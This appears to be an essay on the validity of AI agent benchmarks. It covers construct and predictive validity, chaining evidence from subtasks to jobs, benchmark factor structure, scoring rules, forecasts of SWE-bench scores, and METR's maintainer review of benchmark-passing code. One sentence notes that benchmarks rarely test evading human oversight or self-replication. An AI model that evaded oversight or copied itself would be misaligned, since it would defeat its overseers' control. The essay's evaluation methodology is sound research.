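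*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies several kinds of validity from psychology to tests of AI agents. A test has content validity if its tasks cover the whole ability, so a flight-booking test with only direct flights lacks it. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliability. None concerned evading human oversight or self-replication, although separate agent tests such as RepliBench do cover self-replication.

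Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In one benchmark that Caban discusses, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. If another agent scores 60% and its successes include all of those tasks, it has solved only about 35% of the remaining tasks (22 of every 62). Graders can also reject good work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the booking loophole in detail. The designers expected agents to refuse to change a basic-economy ticket, but Claude Opus 4.5 found that the airline's rules allowed a cabin upgrade first and a change of flights afterwards. It failed the task, although an agent that did nothing would presumably have passed.

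Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts results outside the test. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. Caban describes a study that compared these simulated customers with real people in four countries. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

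Caban proposes multiplying validities across the steps of an evaluation. If an evaluation keeps 70% of its validity when designers write the tasks, 80% when they simulate users and 75% when they grade, this method gives an upper limit of 42%. Caban calls the method a heuristic, and 42% isn't a true upper limit. If the same tasks are faulty in all three ways, the losses overlap and as much as 70% could be left. Caban also could not quantify the grading step for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper.

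### From passing subtasks to doing a job

Suppose an agent passes separate tests of searching, form-filling and payment, and a travel company wants to know whether it can do a booking clerk's job. Concluding from these tests that it can requires a chain of inferences, each with its own premise.

| Inference | Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From the tested subtasks to others like them | The tests are a fair sample and the grading is correct | Results on new subtasks, with some graded by hand |
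| From subtasks to a whole booking | The calculation allows for dependence, handovers and recovery from mistakes | Full runs, at least on short bookings |
| From test bookings to customers' requests | The two have a similar mix and difficulty | A random sample of the company's past requests |
| From the tested agent to the one in use | The model, scaffold, tools and budget are the same, or the differences don't matter | A retest after each change |
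| From the agent's bookings to bookings that staff have checked | Staff catch the kinds of error this agent makes | Grades for the same bookings before and after the check |
| From checked bookings to the job | Bookings are most of the job, and the remaining errors are tolerable | A comparison with clerks, and a decision about acceptable errors |

Milestones, splitting and capability graphs address only the second row. The last row also requires a value judgement, because no test can determine how many ruined holidays the company should accept.

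### When sound studies do not combine

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even good evidence for every link may not support the conclusion. Two studies form a chain only if the first ends where the second begins. Reynolds compares them on five points: the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product built on it. These results don't show that the checked memos are reliable. If the product's search misses a controlling case in 20% of requests, and nobody checks for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are still defective.

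Similarly, companies advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, in which two of these tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The second kind of failure can occur even when the studies match on all five points. Suppose two agents each write 100 memos. The weaker agent makes a serious error in 40 of them and the stronger agent in 10, and lawyers catch 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%. Multiplying the stronger agent's 10% error rate by the 10% of errors that lawyers miss gives an estimated final error rate of 1%. But the weaker agent may mostly invent citations, which are easy to spot, while the stronger one mostly omits cases. If the lawyers catch 39 of the weaker agent's errors and 6 of the stronger agent's, the stronger agent's final error rate is 4%, higher than the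 weaker agent's 1%.

The correct calculation is:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes d

Here B is an agent's benchmark result, D is the state of its draft and Z is the state of the memo after review. The error came from using one catch rate for all agents, P(Z | D), instead of the rate for agents with that benchmark result, P(Z | D, B), which the formula requires. Milestone estimates have the same error when the success rate for a stage, measured from a prepared start, differs from the rate for that stage in a full run.

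The principle is logically sound, since one counterexample is enough to show that two supported links don't guarantee a supported chain. But it doesn't show how often chains fail or by how much, and most of Reynolds's examples are constructed. Imperfect evidence can still bound an estimate. In the memo example, the lawyers missed five errors in total. If they added none of their own, the stronger agent's final error rate is at most 5%, however those five are divided between the agents.

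In the milestone experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the estimate was 1 percentage point too low for one task and 40 points too low for another when only the final answer counted (a change of outcome, in Reynolds's terms).

Reynolds anticipates the objection that the second kind of failure is really the first, because the mismatch would have been visible if the studies had recorded invented citations and omitted cases separately. Reynolds accepts this and recommends recording more detail where a later inference needs it, but evaluators must guess in advance which details will matter. Keeping the result for every task helps, because an average can stay nearly the same while individual results change a lot. In one dataset that Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to questions typically changed the average score by less than one percentage point, although scores on individual questions changed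 by nearly seven points on average.

The alternative is to skip the chain and measure the job directly. In a hypothetical case, Reynolds has a law firm test a product on 200 of its own requests, with a limit of 3% on final defects. One defective memo in 200 gives an upper bound of 2.35% on the defect rate at 95% confidence, so the product passes. Two give an upper bound of 3.11%, which leaves open whether the product meets the limit. Direct measurement is clearly better than reasoning from subtasks for a travel company with thousands of past requests, but nobody can measure an attack on a power grid this way, so that estimate has to rely on the chain.

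### One capability or many?

A new benchmark of office work, for example, adds little if it measures the same thing as existing benchmarks. Researchers can check this with a structural test, which looks for a separate factor behind the new scores, or a predictive test, which tries to predict the new scores from the existing ones. Zhu (2026) used both tests in *One Capability or Many?*, and the two gave different answers.

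The data came from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meant to resemble paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

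For the structural test, Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than would be expected by chance in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, explaining as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The next explained as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, well short of the 1.57 required. The economic benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own, even after Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date.

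To test prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation, and a version with three factors explained 80.8%. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, the three-factor version reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks when each was examined individually.

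These results are compatible because a second ability can be too weak to stand out among 96 configurations and still improve predictions slightly. The gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, because the three-factor version improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more. The gain appeared with linear models, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu predicted each hidden economic benchmark with help from the other three, and did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

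Anyone who claims an estimate is valid should name the test that supports the claim. For someone choosing a model, one general score captures most of the difference between models, and the separate scores add a little. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind that general score. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for this drop included zero.

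Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusts for model size instead, which is possible for open models whose developers publish it. Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, so its main "ability" is mostly size. Scaling-law models, he argues, include size but ignore measurement error, so they fit quirks of particular benchmarks. In Kearns's own model, size influences a few abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with some error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach, though the abilities still overlapped a good deal. According to Zhu, Kearns's adjustment for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

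### What a finite number of tests can establish

Every claim about an ability covers more tasks than anyone has tested. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a finite number of tests can and cannot support such a claim.

The favourable case concerns average success rates. Suppose an evaluator wants to know an agent's success rate at each of m travel companies, whose customers make different mixes of requests. If the companies have no kinds of request in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, and the work grows in proportion to m. If the requests overlap, the evaluator can test the agent on one shared mixture and reweight the results for each company, as in importance sampling. The number of tests needed to get every rate within ε of the truth, with probability 1 − δ, is then at most proportional to:

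(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how far the companies' requests differ from the best shared mixture, and it is zero if every company has the same mix of requests. If no request is more than twice as common at any company as in the shared mixture, 1 + V is at most 2. Going from 10 companies to 1,000 then less than doubles the number of tests needed (for δ = 5%), whereas testing each company separately would take at least 100 times as many.

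A claim that an agent is right every time is hard to verify by testing. If a request has 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible requests. An agent that fails on 1,000 of them would fail about one random test in 1.1 billion. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, choosing tests more cleverly does not help much if the evaluator can see only the agent's answers and knows nothing about how it produces them.

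This is a worst-case result. Real agents' mistakes often follow patterns that evaluators can look for. A thousand failures in a trillion hardly matter to ordinary customers, but they matter a great deal if an attacker is searching for them. A finite test can therefore support the claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests of this kind, but not that it never fails, unless the evaluator also knows something about how the agent works.

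### Checking predictions

The most direct check on a method is to hide some results, predict them and compare the predictions with the actual results. Hiding tasks shows whether the method works on new tasks. Researchers have to hide related tasks together, as Nguyen and Fithian did. The further the hidden tasks are from the familiar ones, the harder the check, as ADeLe's results showed.

Leaving some models out of the fit and then predicting their scores shows whether a method works on new models. The models left out should be the newest, since evaluators want to predict models that don't exist yet. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For the best models of each period, predicting benchmark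 scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 when they first predicted a model's Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer) and then converted it to a benchmark score.

Predictions given as probabilities need a scoring rule, such as the Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)² over all predictions, where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports three forecasts that can be scored this way, from a survey of 421 people, on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025.

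| Risk area | Median forecast | Rating raised? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 |

The average is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the calculation is the same for 3,000 runs of an agent.

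The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Counting how often a forecast was on the right side of 50% doesn't have this property, because a forecaster who believes 60% would get the same score by saying 99%.

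A predictor is calibrated if events that it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A calibrated predictor can still fail to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Predicting 50% for every task is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Predicting 90% for the easy tasks and 10% for the hard ones is equally calibrated but has a better score of 0.09. Checking calibration also takes a lot of data. With 20 tasks at a predicted 70%, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate by about 10 percentage points.

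The Brier score is a poor choice for rare successes. If an agent's true success rate is 1 in 1,000 and a method predicts 1 in 100,000, the error raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.1%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the method gave to the actual outcome, is also proper, and the same error raises its expected value by about 46%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for comparing milestone estimates with splitting.

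### A forecast for the start of 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast agents' scores in January 2026. They made two forecasts for one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The "high elicitation" forecast was for the best agents anyone would build. The "low elicitation" forecast was for models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

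| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Epoch AI gives the results for the best agents and for RE-Bench at the end of 2025. The RE-Bench result is based on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The simple-scaffold result comes from the SWE-bench team's own run in February 2026, which Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. The comparison isn't exact, because the team's scaffold gives models only a command line.

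The forecast for the best agents was 6 percentage points too high, which is within the method's typical error. But a forecast of no progress beyond the 71.7% already credited to OpenAI's o3 would have been only 9 points too low. Other forecasts were also too high. The median forecast in the survey was 88%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a forecast of 85% for mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

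The forecast for the simple scaffold was 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected elaborate scaffolds to score 33 points higher than simple ones, but the actual gap was about 4. Newer models could evidently do much of what older ones had needed scaffolds for. The researchers had warned that models trained to reason at length might make their forecasts too cautious. They expected simple agents to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows one at 97% by September 2026. An estimate of how much a scaffold adds can therefore go out of date within a year, even if the forecast of the models' general ability is about right.

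By then, the score had become a much weaker measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models had increasingly seen the problems in training. OpenAI also checked the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. One cause, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. A model that solved every problem in its own way might therefore score at most about 84%. Scores of 97% suggest that newer models often produce the particular solution the tests require, and memory may be part of the reason. An accurate forecast of these scores can therefore reveal less about ability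 than it seems to.

### From test scores to real use

The best direct evidence on whether these scores carry over to real work comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes written by AI models, without telling them who wrote each one. 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

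Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem.

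The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise, so the gap doesn't measure a fixed limit on what the models could do. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be different for current models. METR also found signs that the models' scores from maintainers were improving more slowly than their automated scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

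The benchmark still helped to rank models, which METR doesn't dispute, but a score of 60% did not mean that a model could resolve 60% of a project's problems to its maintainers' satisfaction. If a longer task includes the stage "fix the bug", the automated pass rate overestimates success at that stage when the next one depends on code that other people can maintain.

Evidence about the effects of AI is even thinner. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could then solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. A survey that Epoch AI analysed shows a similar gap between scores and effects, but in this case the effect was larger than expected. Respondents were almost exactly right about a difficult mathematics benchmark (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), but they expected three leading AI companies to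 have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including review and revision. This would measure the job itself, and evaluators could then check which subtask scores had predicted the result.
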